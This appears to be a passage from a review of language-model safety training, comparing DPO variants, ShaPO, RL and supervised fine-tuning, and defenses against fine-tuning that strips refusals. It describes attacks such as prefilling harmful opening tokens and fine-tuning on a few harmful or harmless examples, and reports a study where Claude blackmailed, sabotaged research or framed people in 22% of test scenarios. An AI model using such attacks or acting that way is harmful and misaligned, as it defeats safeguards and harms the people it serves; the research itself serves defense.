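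DPO can also fail outright. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to train a small Portuguese model with DPO before switching to supervised refusal training. In one attempt the training metrics were almost perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful prompts. DPO's metrics compare the probabilities of two finished answers, so a model can rank the refusal higher while its most likely first word still begins a compliant reply. A test of one small model on 16 prompts is little evidence about DPO in general, but it does show that a good preference score is no evidence of refusals without checking the answers the model generates.

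## Preference-trained models on unfamiliar safety tests

Training methods are hard to compare when each uses different training data. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by training several open models on one dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, where each prompt has two answers and a label for the safer one. They compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO, four variants of DPO and their own method, ShaPO (sharpness-aware preference optimization). They tested every model on four sets of harmful prompts from other sources.

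The four DPO variants differ mainly in how they treat labels that may be wrong. Let $m=\beta\log(q_w/q_l)$ be the model's margin on a pair, so that DPO's loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$.

- IPO penalizes the squared distance between the log-ratio and a fixed target, which stops the gap from widening forever.
- cDPO assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong and mixes in the loss for the reversed pair.
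- rDPO subtracts the reversed loss and rescales the result, which cancels the average effect of wrong labels.
- Dr.DPO gives more weight to pairs whose label the model already finds probable, on the theory that the others are more often mistakes.

### How ShaPO works

ShaPO trains the model against a small, damaging change to its own weights. It proceeds in four steps:

1. Fit a linear probe. The model, with its weights frozen, processes answers labelled safe or unsafe, and a linear classifier learns to tell them apart from the last layer's activations. The classifier's direction is $p$.
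2. Select weights. Each MLP layer has a set of output vectors $v_j$, the same "value vectors" that Lee and colleagues searched for toxic ones in GPT-2. ShaPO scores each by $|v_j\cdot p|$ and keeps the top 1%, which form the subspace $\mathcal{S}$.
3. Take a worst-case step. With $g_{\mathcal S}$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the selected weights, the step is $\epsilon=\rho\,g_{\mathcal S}/\|g_{\mathcal S}\|$. To first order, no other change of length $\rho$ within the subspace raises the loss more.
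4. Update. ShaPO computes the gradient at the disturbed weights $\theta+\epsilon$ and applies it to the original weights $\theta$. The update moves all the weights, although the disturbance covered only the selected ones.

This helps because, to first order, the gradient at $\theta+\epsilon$ is the gradient of $\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\rho\,\|g_{\mathcal S}(\theta)\|$, so the update lowers both the loss and its steepness in the selected directions. Yang and colleagues used the worst-case step only once every five updates, but it still increased the training time of LLaMA-3-8B from 46 to 89 minutes.

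They tested two versions. ShaPO-T works on a loss computed from token probabilities, such as DPO's. ShaPO-R replaces the hard label with a target from a reward model $R$, trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF data:

$$t=\sigma\big(\beta_r[R(y_w)-R(y_l)]\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\big[t\log p_\theta+(1-t)\log(1-p_\theta)\big],$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to $y_w$ being the better answer.

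The choice of 1% comes from the experiment in which Yang and colleagues perturbed neurons in order of their similarity to the probe. Fewer than 0.5% of neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in the loss, and the top 1% accounted for over 90%. Equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons accounted for much less. But the experiment measured the training loss, not refusals. It is also uncertain what the probe detects. For LLaMA-3.2-3B, nearly half of the 20 vocabulary tokens closest to the probe's direction were obscenities, while for Qwen2.5-7B most were unrelated fragments. The probe may partly detect rude language, which is only one kind of unsafe content.

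### Results on four unfamiliar test sets

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of LLaMA-3-8B in percent, first according to the classifier MD-Judge and then a safety classifier from Nvidia. The last two columns average over both judges and all four sets. These averages appear to count every prompt equally, so larger sets weigh more.

| Method | Do-Not-Answer | HarmBench | HH-RLHF | SaladBench | Average | Average, Qwen2.5-7B |
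|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 54.6 / 12.4 | 87.5 / 23.5 | 65.1 / 19.9 | 73.1 / 23.3 | 46.3 | 23.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.5 / 33.5 | 93.5 / 81.5 | 69.3 / 47.5 | 75.1 / 58.7 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| cDPO | 22.4 / 13.9 | 61.0 / 44.0 | 30.3 / 13.3 | 42.5 / 26.4 | 30.7 | 21.3 |
| DPO | 14.2 / 7.8 | 41.0 / 28.5 | 23.1 / 10.3 | 31.6 / 19.8 | 22.9 | 14.4 |
| IPO | 14.3 / 7.4 | 33.5 / 17.5 | 21.7 / 8.3 | 30.1 / 15.7 | 20.4 | 14.0 |
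| rDPO | 1.2 / 0.5 | 6.0 / 1.5 | 6.9 / 2.3 | 5.4 / 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Dr.DPO | 1.0 / 0.0 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 4.6 / 0.4 | 3.5 / 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| ShaPO-T | 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.0 | 2.9 / 0.2 | 2.5 / 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| ShaPO-R | 0.5 / 0.0 | 0.5 / 0.0 | 1.9 / 0.1 | 1.1 / 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The two ShaPO versions have the lowest averages, but some of the differences are tiny. The HarmBench rates are multiples of 0.5%, which implies 200 prompts, so ShaPO's 0.5% is one failure and Dr.DPO's 2.0% is four.

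Supervised fine-tuning made both models less safe than no safety training. Poor generalization does not explain this, because the fine-tuned LLaMA model did just as badly on held-out prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF itself, with an attack success rate of 69.9% according to MD-Judge. The likely cause is that the preferred answer in a pair only has to be safer than the other one, so it may still be harmful. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy that answer regardless, whereas DPO trains it on the difference between the two.

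The other methods also did about as well on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar ones. As scored by MD-Judge, DPO's ASR was 26.6% on familiar prompts and 28.8% on unfamiliar ones. The rates were 4.4% and 3.7% for Dr.DPO, and 1.1% and 1.3% for ShaPO-R. The methods therefore differ mainly in how thoroughly they taught the model to refuse, and much less in how well refusals carried over to new prompts. The main exception is HarmBench, where DPO's ASR was 41.0%.

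The slopes of the losses may explain part of the ranking. DPO pushes the margin $m$ up with force $\sigma(-m)$, which shrinks as the margin grows. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, cDPO pushes the margin back down once it exceeds $\log 9\approx 2.2$. The upward push from rDPO never falls below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)=0.125$, even on pairs the model already orders correctly. Every method had the same learning rate and number of epochs, so methods that push harder would raise the margin more, and longer training might narrow the gap for DPO. The slopes do not explain Dr.DPO's low rates, which may be due more to wrong or ambiguous labels in the dataset.

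Yang and colleagues reported win rates against the dataset's preferred answers, but these also measure safety. They did not report needless refusals or general ability, so their results cannot show whether the models with low ASRs got worse on either.

### How much comes from the worst-case step?

Yang and colleagues also applied the worst-case step to plain DPO on LLaMA-3-8B. The MD-Judge average on unfamiliar prompts fell from 28.8% to 26.3%, while the rate on familiar prompts rose from 26.6% to 27.3%. On unfamiliar prompts, disturbing all the weights instead of the selected 1% gave 26.8%, about half a point worse, and disturbing randomly selected weights gave 28.6%.

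The much lower rates in the main table depend on a better starting loss. ShaPO-R's headline results match a version built on Dr.DPO, and a second ablation separates the ingredients (MD-Judge average on unfamiliar prompts):

| Training | Built on DPO | Built on Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting loss alone | 28.8% | 3.7% |
| With reward model | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| With reward model and worst-case step | 16.0% | 1.3% |

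Changing from DPO to Dr.DPO lowers the failure rate by 25 percentage points. The reward model then lowers it by 1.5 more, and the worst-case step by about 1. That last reduction is two-fifths of the failures that remained, which could matter in a system that handles millions of requests, but the tables give single values without error bars. ShaPO's advantage over Dr.DPO was larger on Pythia-2.8B, an older and smaller model, where the failure rate averaged over both judges was 23.9% for Dr.DPO, 7.7% for ShaPO-T and 6.9% for ShaPO-R.

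### Training on flipped labels

Yang and colleagues simulated bad data by reversing 10%, 20% or 40% of the training labels for Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, then measured win rates on clean validation prompts. DPO's win rate fell sharply as the share of reversed labels rose, and the win rates of the variants designed for noisy labels fell less. ShaPO-T had a higher win rate than all of these methods, and ShaPO-R had the highest at every noise level.

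The result for ShaPO-R follows almost directly from its loss. Reversing a label swaps $y_w$ and $y_l$, which turns $t$ into $1-t$ and $p_\theta$ into $1-p_\theta$, so the two terms of the loss change places and their sum stays the same. In the form given above, the loss does not depend on which answer is labeled "preferred", because the reward model determines the preference. That reward model was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, so ShaPO-R still had access to good judgments of the same kind of data. This is a sensible way to cope with noisy labels if a good reward model exists, but it is not evidence that the worst-case step helps. The result for ShaPO-T is better evidence, because ShaPO-T does not use a reward model.

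### Testing the bypass boundary

Yang and colleagues estimate that the weights can move a distance of $\sqrt{2(\tau-\mathcal L)/\lambda_{\max}}$, which they call the bypass boundary, before behaviour turns unsafe. If the loss can rise by $\tau-\mathcal L=0.5$ before it reaches the threshold, cutting the largest curvature $\lambda_{\max}$ from 100 to 25 raises the boundary from $\sqrt{1/100}=0.1$ to $\sqrt{1/25}=0.2$. In LLaMA-3-8B, ShaPO-T reduced the largest curvature by a similar factor, from 25.2 to 6.2, while DPO reduced it to 15.0 and Dr.DPO to 9.5. If nothing else changed, the formula would give the ShaPO-T model about twice the boundary it had before this training.

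Dropping the slope of the loss can make this estimate too large. The paper's main text keeps the slope in its expansion of the worst-case loss within a distance $\rho$:

$$\mathcal L+\rho\,\|g_{\mathcal S}\|+\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}.$$

Suppose the slope has length 5 and points in the sharpest direction. The boundary is then the solution of $5\delta+\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\delta^2=0.5$, which is 0.062 for a curvature of 100 and 0.083 for a curvature of 25. Flattening the loss extends the boundary by a third, instead of doubling it as it would with zero slope. A zero slope is also a doubtful assumption for DPO, whose loss keeps falling however large the margin gets. The slope is also the term that ShaPO's update reduces most directly.

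Even with zero slope, a quadratic estimate describes the loss only very close to the current weights. At a curvature of 25, the quadratic term reaches 0.5 at a distance of 0.2. If the true loss also contains a cubic term $100\,\delta^3$, the loss rises by another 0.8 at that distance and far exceeds the threshold. A certificate would need a proven limit on how fast the curvature can change. The estimate also covers only changes to the selected weights, and its threshold applies to the training loss, not to the model's answers. Yang and colleagues did not test robustness directly by perturbing the finished models and counting their refusals.

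A wide boundary would not ensure good behaviour on unfamiliar prompts either. The paper derives a generalization bound that tightens as the loss becomes flatter, but the bound applies only to new prompts from the training distribution. The evidence linking flatter weights to results on the four outside test sets is therefore experimental, and the cleanest example is the drop from 28.8% to 26.3% with plain DPO.

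### Does reinforcement learning generalize better than imitation?

The poor results for supervised fine-tuning fit an older claim that reinforcement learning generalizes better. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested this claim on LLaMA 7B, an early open model, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained the model to summarize Reddit posts and then gave it news articles to summarize. They also took models that others had trained to follow instructions and tested them on an unfamiliar mix of instructions and on requests with several steps. GPT-4 compared each output with a reference answer.

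RLHF outperformed supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar inputs, but it also did so on familiar ones. Both methods lost about the same amount of performance on the news articles and the easier instructions. RLHF clearly lost less only on the multi-step requests. Kirk and colleagues called the results mixed once they controlled for performance on familiar inputs.

The reward model may explain part of RLHF's advantage over supervised fine-tuning. Kirk and colleagues also sampled 16 answers from the supervised model and used the reward model to pick the best one, without any reinforcement learning. This method beat supervised fine-tuning on both tasks and RLHF on summarization, though none of the tests concerned safety.

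*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that no training method of this kind should generalize far, because safety training mostly makes existing refusals more likely and leaves the ability to produce harmful content in place. This argument does not settle whether refusals generalize further under one method than another.

### Comparisons on safety

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, which introduced a method called TARS (training adaptive reasoners for safety), provides the closest comparison. The researchers started with Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct and gave it light supervised training to reason in writing before answering. They then continued with reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning or DPO, using the same prompts and about the same computation. The supervised version was trained on eight answers per prompt from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger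 model. A fourth version used reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

TARS rewards safe answers to harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones. When the researchers trained on harmful prompts alone, the model learned to refuse even harmless requests, and its reasoning deteriorated. They therefore trained each version on five mixtures of harmful and harmless prompts, and plotted resistance to automated jailbreaks against willingness to answer harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

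TARS had the best trade-off. Reinforcement learning without reasoning also did better overall than supervised fine-tuning with reasoning, although the order reversed under one type of attack. Changing the mixture had little effect on supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and the supervised models tended to overfit to familiar prompts. When the written reasoning ended properly, the ASR was 5.6% for TARS and 27.0% for the supervised model under one type of attack, and 7.2% and 17.3% under another. These large differences are more convincing than an ASR alone because the models were also tested on harmless prompts. However, they come from one small model, and the supervised model imitated another model's answers while TARS learned from its own.

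In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) found a smaller advantage in larger reasoning models. They fine-tuned two models on three safety datasets and also ran reinforcement learning on the prompts from one of them, STAR-1. The table gives two safety scores from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. AttaQ uses a reward model to score answers to adversarial questions, and AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses requests that regulations or company policies prohibit.

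| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: AttaQ / AIR-Bench | Qwen3-8B: AttaQ / AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.37 / 0.26 | 0.73 / 0.40 |
| Supervised, SafeChain data | 0.37 / 0.25 | 0.49 / 0.29 |
| Supervised, R2D-R1 data | 0.56 / 0.41 | 0.75 / 0.43 |
| Supervised, STAR-1 data | 0.76 / 0.59 | 0.78 / 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.81 / 0.58 |

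With the same prompts, reinforcement learning added 0.02 or 0.03 on AttaQ and 0.07 on AIR-Bench. Changing the supervised dataset moved the AttaQ score by as much as 0.39, so the data mattered far more than the method, at least across these datasets. The match between data and model also mattered. STAR-1, which consists of answers from DeepSeek-R1, raised the AttaQ score of the DeepSeek-derived model by 0.39 but that of IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview by only 0.02. Neither benchmark penalizes needless refusals, so part of reinforcement learning's small advantage could come from refusing more often in general.

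Other recent results show that reinforcement learning can improve behaviour outside its training data, but not that it does so better than imitation. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports modest gains on a benchmark of moral choices after training a reasoning model to recognize malicious requests and avoid harmful detail. On a larger scale, in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues added a small amount of data on traits such as honesty and openness to correction to OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning. The model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than one given the same amount of training without the added data. Training on health conversations alone also reduced deception and reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task) in other fields, but the experiment did not include a comparison with a supervised model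 trained on the same conversations.

### The dispute over supervised data

Most direct replies to the claim that reinforcement learning (RL) generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) concern reasoning tasks. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) revisited an influential experiment from earlier that year, which gave rise to the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained a Qwen model with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told it to use other symbols.

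A model trained with supervised fine-tuning solved 98% of familiar puzzles but none with renamed commands. When Lin and colleagues showed it the new instructions but scored its answers by the old ones, it succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still play but was ignoring the instructions, which had never varied in training. They then gave the commands random names in each training example, and success with unfamiliar commands rose to between 84% and 92%. Adding written reasoning to the examples raised it to between 97% and 100%, compared with 55% to 76% for reinforcement learning.

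The failure resembles the one in the artificial-language experiment, where models refused familiar unsafe prompts but not the same prompts with an unfamiliar task token. More varied wording in the safety data might help in both cases, but neither experiment tested this.

The amount of training data matters as well as its variety. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, pointed out that reinforcement learning usually uses several attempts at each problem, while supervised fine-tuning uses one correct solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one solution per problem scored lower, but fine-tuning on about 138,000 attempts, as many as reinforcement learning had used, generalized about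 as well. Fine-tuning on a mixture of 90% attempts from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a stronger model did better than reinforcement learning.

These replies weaken the claim that imitation inherently generalizes poorly, but they don't make reinforcement learning unnecessary. In both studies, the best supervised data came largely from models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on the task. The results may only partly carry over to safety. About 98,000 of the 138,000 attempts had wrong final answers, and Hou and colleagues suggest that these helped because they still contained correct intermediate steps. A harmful answer is a much less promising example for teaching refusal.

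Reinforcement learning does not always preserve reasoning ability better than supervised training. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, the DeepSeek-derived model scored higher on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning (49.5%) than after supervised training on STAR-1 (46.9%). But Qwen3-8B scored lower on a graduate-level science test after reinforcement learning (58.3%) than after supervised training (59.8%).

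The best evidence about supervised data for safety comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. These tests measure whether an AI agent takes harmful actions on its own initiative, not whether it refuses harmful requests. Before further training, the model misbehaved in 22% of cases. Supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in similar situations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the conduct, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger dataset of this type reduced it to about 1%.

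Kutasov and colleagues matched that result with a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which users faced ethical dilemmas and the model gave them advice. These conversations looked much less like the test, and the model trained on them also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. The researchers report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same sets of prompts, but give no figures. The supervised results depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, and when the researchers left out that step, the rate of misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

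## Further training on few or harmless examples

Companies that build products on a safety-trained model often fine-tune it further on their own examples, which seldom include refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how such fine-tuning affects safety in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's service, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone can download.

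Before and after fine-tuning, each model responded to 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The attack success rate (ASR) in the table counts only responses that scored 5, so it leaves out milder failures.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
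| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Training on ten harmful examples affected GPT-3.5 Turbo much more than Llama-2. Ordinary data did less damage than harmful data, but it is harder for a company to screen out of its customers' training data because it contains nothing harmful for a filter to detect. For Llama-2, a higher learning rate and smaller batches increased the loss of safety.

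Qi and colleagues also tried mixing safety examples into the training data of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples cut the attack success rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. When the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, adding 250 safety examples cut the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better. Every mixture left the model less safe than it was before fine-tuning.

Exact figures from such experiments warrant some caution. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that researchers usually run each experiment once with one set of parameters, and that different judges may disagree about the same answer. Findings also conflict on whether more passes through the data increase the harm. But the effect has appeared repeatedly, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports it in models that process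 sound.

### Refusals that depend on their opening words

A year later, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed an explanation: safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. They paired each of the 330 requests $x$ with a harmful answer $y$ and had a safety-trained model and its base model read both, token by token. At each position $k$ they compared the two models' probabilities for the next token:

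$$D_k=\sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}.$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. This is the KL divergence from the RLHF penalty, calculated separately for each position. Suppose only two continuations are possible, refusing and complying. If the base model refuses with probability 5% and the safety-trained model with probability 95%, the divergence is 2.65. If the probabilities are 50% and 55%, it is 0.005.

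For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, the divergence between the safety-trained and base models was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

The opening of an answer also strongly affects the rest. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. When Qi and colleagues started the base model's answers with a refusal phrase, its attack success rate (ASR) fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, although this model had received no safety training. When they started the safety-trained model's answers with five tokens from a harmful answer, its ASR rose from near zero to 42.1%.

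To see why such refusals are fragile, split the probability of a harmful answer $h$ into two factors:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1).$$

Safety training can lower the attack success rate (ASR) by reducing only the probability that the model opens compliantly. If a model opens compliantly 1% of the time and completes the harmful answer in 60% of those cases, its ASR is 0.6%. If further training raises the rate of compliant openings to 70% and changes nothing else, the ASR becomes 42%.

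Standard methods do little to reduce the second factor. People who write training answers do not normally write ones that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a bad opening for the reward model to penalize.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the openings of responses most. In one run on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the early tokens had the largest gradients, and the ASR rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. Harmless data may have a similar effect because the model had learned to begin helpful answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the answers in many datasets go straight to the point. The model assigns low probability to these direct openings, so the first updates are large, and Qi and colleagues suspect that they also disturb the openings of refusals. Consistent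 with this explanation, the ASR on a dataset of database queries reached 13.6% after ten updates and only 14.9% after more than 600.

### Two ways to protect refusals

The first remedy trains the model to recover from a bad start. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimize

$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big].$$

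In half of the cases, $k$ was zero, which gives ordinary refusal training. In the others, $k$ was between 1 and 100, and the model was trained to refuse after that many tokens of the harmful answer. The second term preserves usefulness by training on harmless prompts $x'$ with the model's own earlier answers $y'$. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2.

This extended the difference from the base model to later tokens in the answer. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, the attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. Against an automated search for jailbreak text, which does not directly supply the start of the answer, it fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

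The second remedy changes the loss used in later fine-tuning, so that the probabilities of the early tokens cannot move far:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right).$$

The gradient for each token is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $w_t=2\sigma(-\beta_t\log q_t)$, where $q_t$ is the probability ratio inside the loss. Both $q_t$ and $w_t$ are 1 when training starts. Once the model has made a token ten times more likely, the weight is 0.02 if $\beta_t=2$ but still 0.89 if $\beta_t=0.1$. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that, which limits changes to the opening while letting the rest of the answer change. Setting $\beta_t$ to 2 for every token also kept the model safe, but accuracy on school mathematics fell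 to 2.1%.

They combined this loss with a warm-up that gradually raises the learning rate over the first ten updates. The table shows results for the two separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose ASR before fine-tuning was 1.5%. In the last column, the model received recovery training before ordinary fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warm-up | Constrained loss | Constrained loss, warm-up | After recovery training |
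|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% | 55.2% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% |

For harmless data, most of the protection comes from the warm-up. On dialogue summaries, the constrained loss alone had almost no effect, while a warm-up with the ordinary loss kept the ASR at 3.8% without reducing task performance. This supports the idea that the first, oversized updates cause much of the damage. Gemma's ASR hardly rose on any of the three harmless datasets even with ordinary fine-tuning, but its learning rate was only a quarter of Llama-2's. For harmful data, the constrained loss is essential, and recovery training leaves the model unprotected against more than half of the requests.

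Later attacks succeeded despite the constrained loss. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 92.11% on Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on only harmless examples with the loss applied. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) found that protecting the first few tokens of an answer stopped shallow attacks but did little against one that changed behaviour later in the answer. The loss also works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning uses it. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers can ensure this, but the developer of a downloadable model cannot.

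The broader aim of making refusals deeper has held up better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, staged training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers. The models trained in stages also resisted harmful openings better.

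### Ordinary fine-tuning of newer models

Newer open models also become less safe after fine-tuning on a few examples. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen. Prior safety training on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals lowered Llama's starting rate to zero, but the rate still rose to 59.6% after fine-tuning on the same 100 examples.

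These rates are far higher than the 16.1% that Llama-2 reached on Alpaca in 2023, partly because Guo and colleagues trained more harshly, with two and a half times the learning rate and much smaller batches. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the training damaged more than refusals. After 5,000 examples the score was 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the model's ASR of 71.2% is weak evidence of its ability to give useful harmful answers.

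LoRA, a common method that uses less compute, does less damage. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. With LoRA, Llama's ASR was only 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000. MMLU stayed above 65% in both cases, so after 5,000 examples the model had lost many of its refusals but kept most of its general capabilities.

Guo and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognize harmful requests but breaks the link between recognition and refusal. Their best evidence is that refusals are easy to restore. After training on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples brought the ASR back to zero, and after training on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. In the Llama model with more prior safety training, starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the model's weights. *Harmfulness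 Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title.

They also claim that the break is in the last layer, but the evidence for this is weaker. Copying the last layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the margin between refusal and compliance. Almost any behaviour would pass this test, because only a rescaling and one matrix multiplication separate that activation from the token scores.

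A similar problem affects their measure of sharpness, which they calculated from the gradients of the log-probability of refusals. In the last layer, it rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for a science quiz. But these gradients tend to grow whenever refusals become less likely, so the loss of refusals may have caused the increase rather than resulted from it. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues give a different geometric account, in which harmful fine-tuning moves the weights out of the safety basin.

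### Choosing examples by their gradients

If some harmless examples do more damage than others, a developer could leave them out. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, do this by the length of each example's gradient, $G_i=\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x_i,y_i;\theta)\|$, which measures how strongly the example pulls on the weights. For each batch, the method has three steps:

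1. Calculate the loss on every example and drop those more than one standard deviation from the batch average.
2. Calculate $G_i$ for the remaining examples.
3. Train on the examples closest to the median $G_i$, up to a fifth of the original batch.

The method needs no safety data but increases computation by 51%. Bach and colleagues tested it by training three models with LoRA on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the ASR and then the average task score, both as percentages averaged over the training stages and three runs.

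| Model | All examples | Random selection | Moderate gradients | Small gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 / 59.1 | 31.1 / 58.9 | 10.2 / 60.9 | 8.4 / 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 / 46.5 | 31.9 / 46.8 | 18.3 / 46.4 | 13.3 / 44.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 / 54.2 | 11.8 / 55.0 | 6.0 / 58.1 | 3.0 / 56.3 |

Selecting examples with moderate gradients made all three models safer with little or no loss in task performance. On Llama and Qwen3, random selection achieved nearly half of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR), so part of the benefit may come from training on less data. Selecting examples with the smallest gradients gave the lowest ASR but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with selecting moderate ones. Llama's ASR with moderate gradients had a standard deviation of 17 points, mostly because it varied widely from one stage to the next.

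The discarded examples look harmless. In a sample of 10,000 from Dolly, those with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for moderate gradients and 201.7 for small ones. Many of the large-gradient examples asked the model to classify something or answer a closed question, where it would normally have given a longer reply. This matches the earlier explanation about openings. If the loss is an average over tokens, as is usual, the first five tokens carry over 40% of the weight in an 11-token answer but only 2.5% in a 200-token one.

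Bach and colleagues prefer another explanation, that large gradients pull the model back towards its state before safety training. The Qwen model trained on examples with large gradients ended up slightly closer to its base model, with a KL divergence of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for moderate gradients. Clipping, which shrinks large gradients without removing any examples, lowered Qwen2.5's ASR only from 36.7% to 31.2%. They conclude that the examples themselves matter, not just the size of the updates. This test is not decisive, because their optimizer already rescales each update according to the size of recent gradients, which weakens the effect of clipping.

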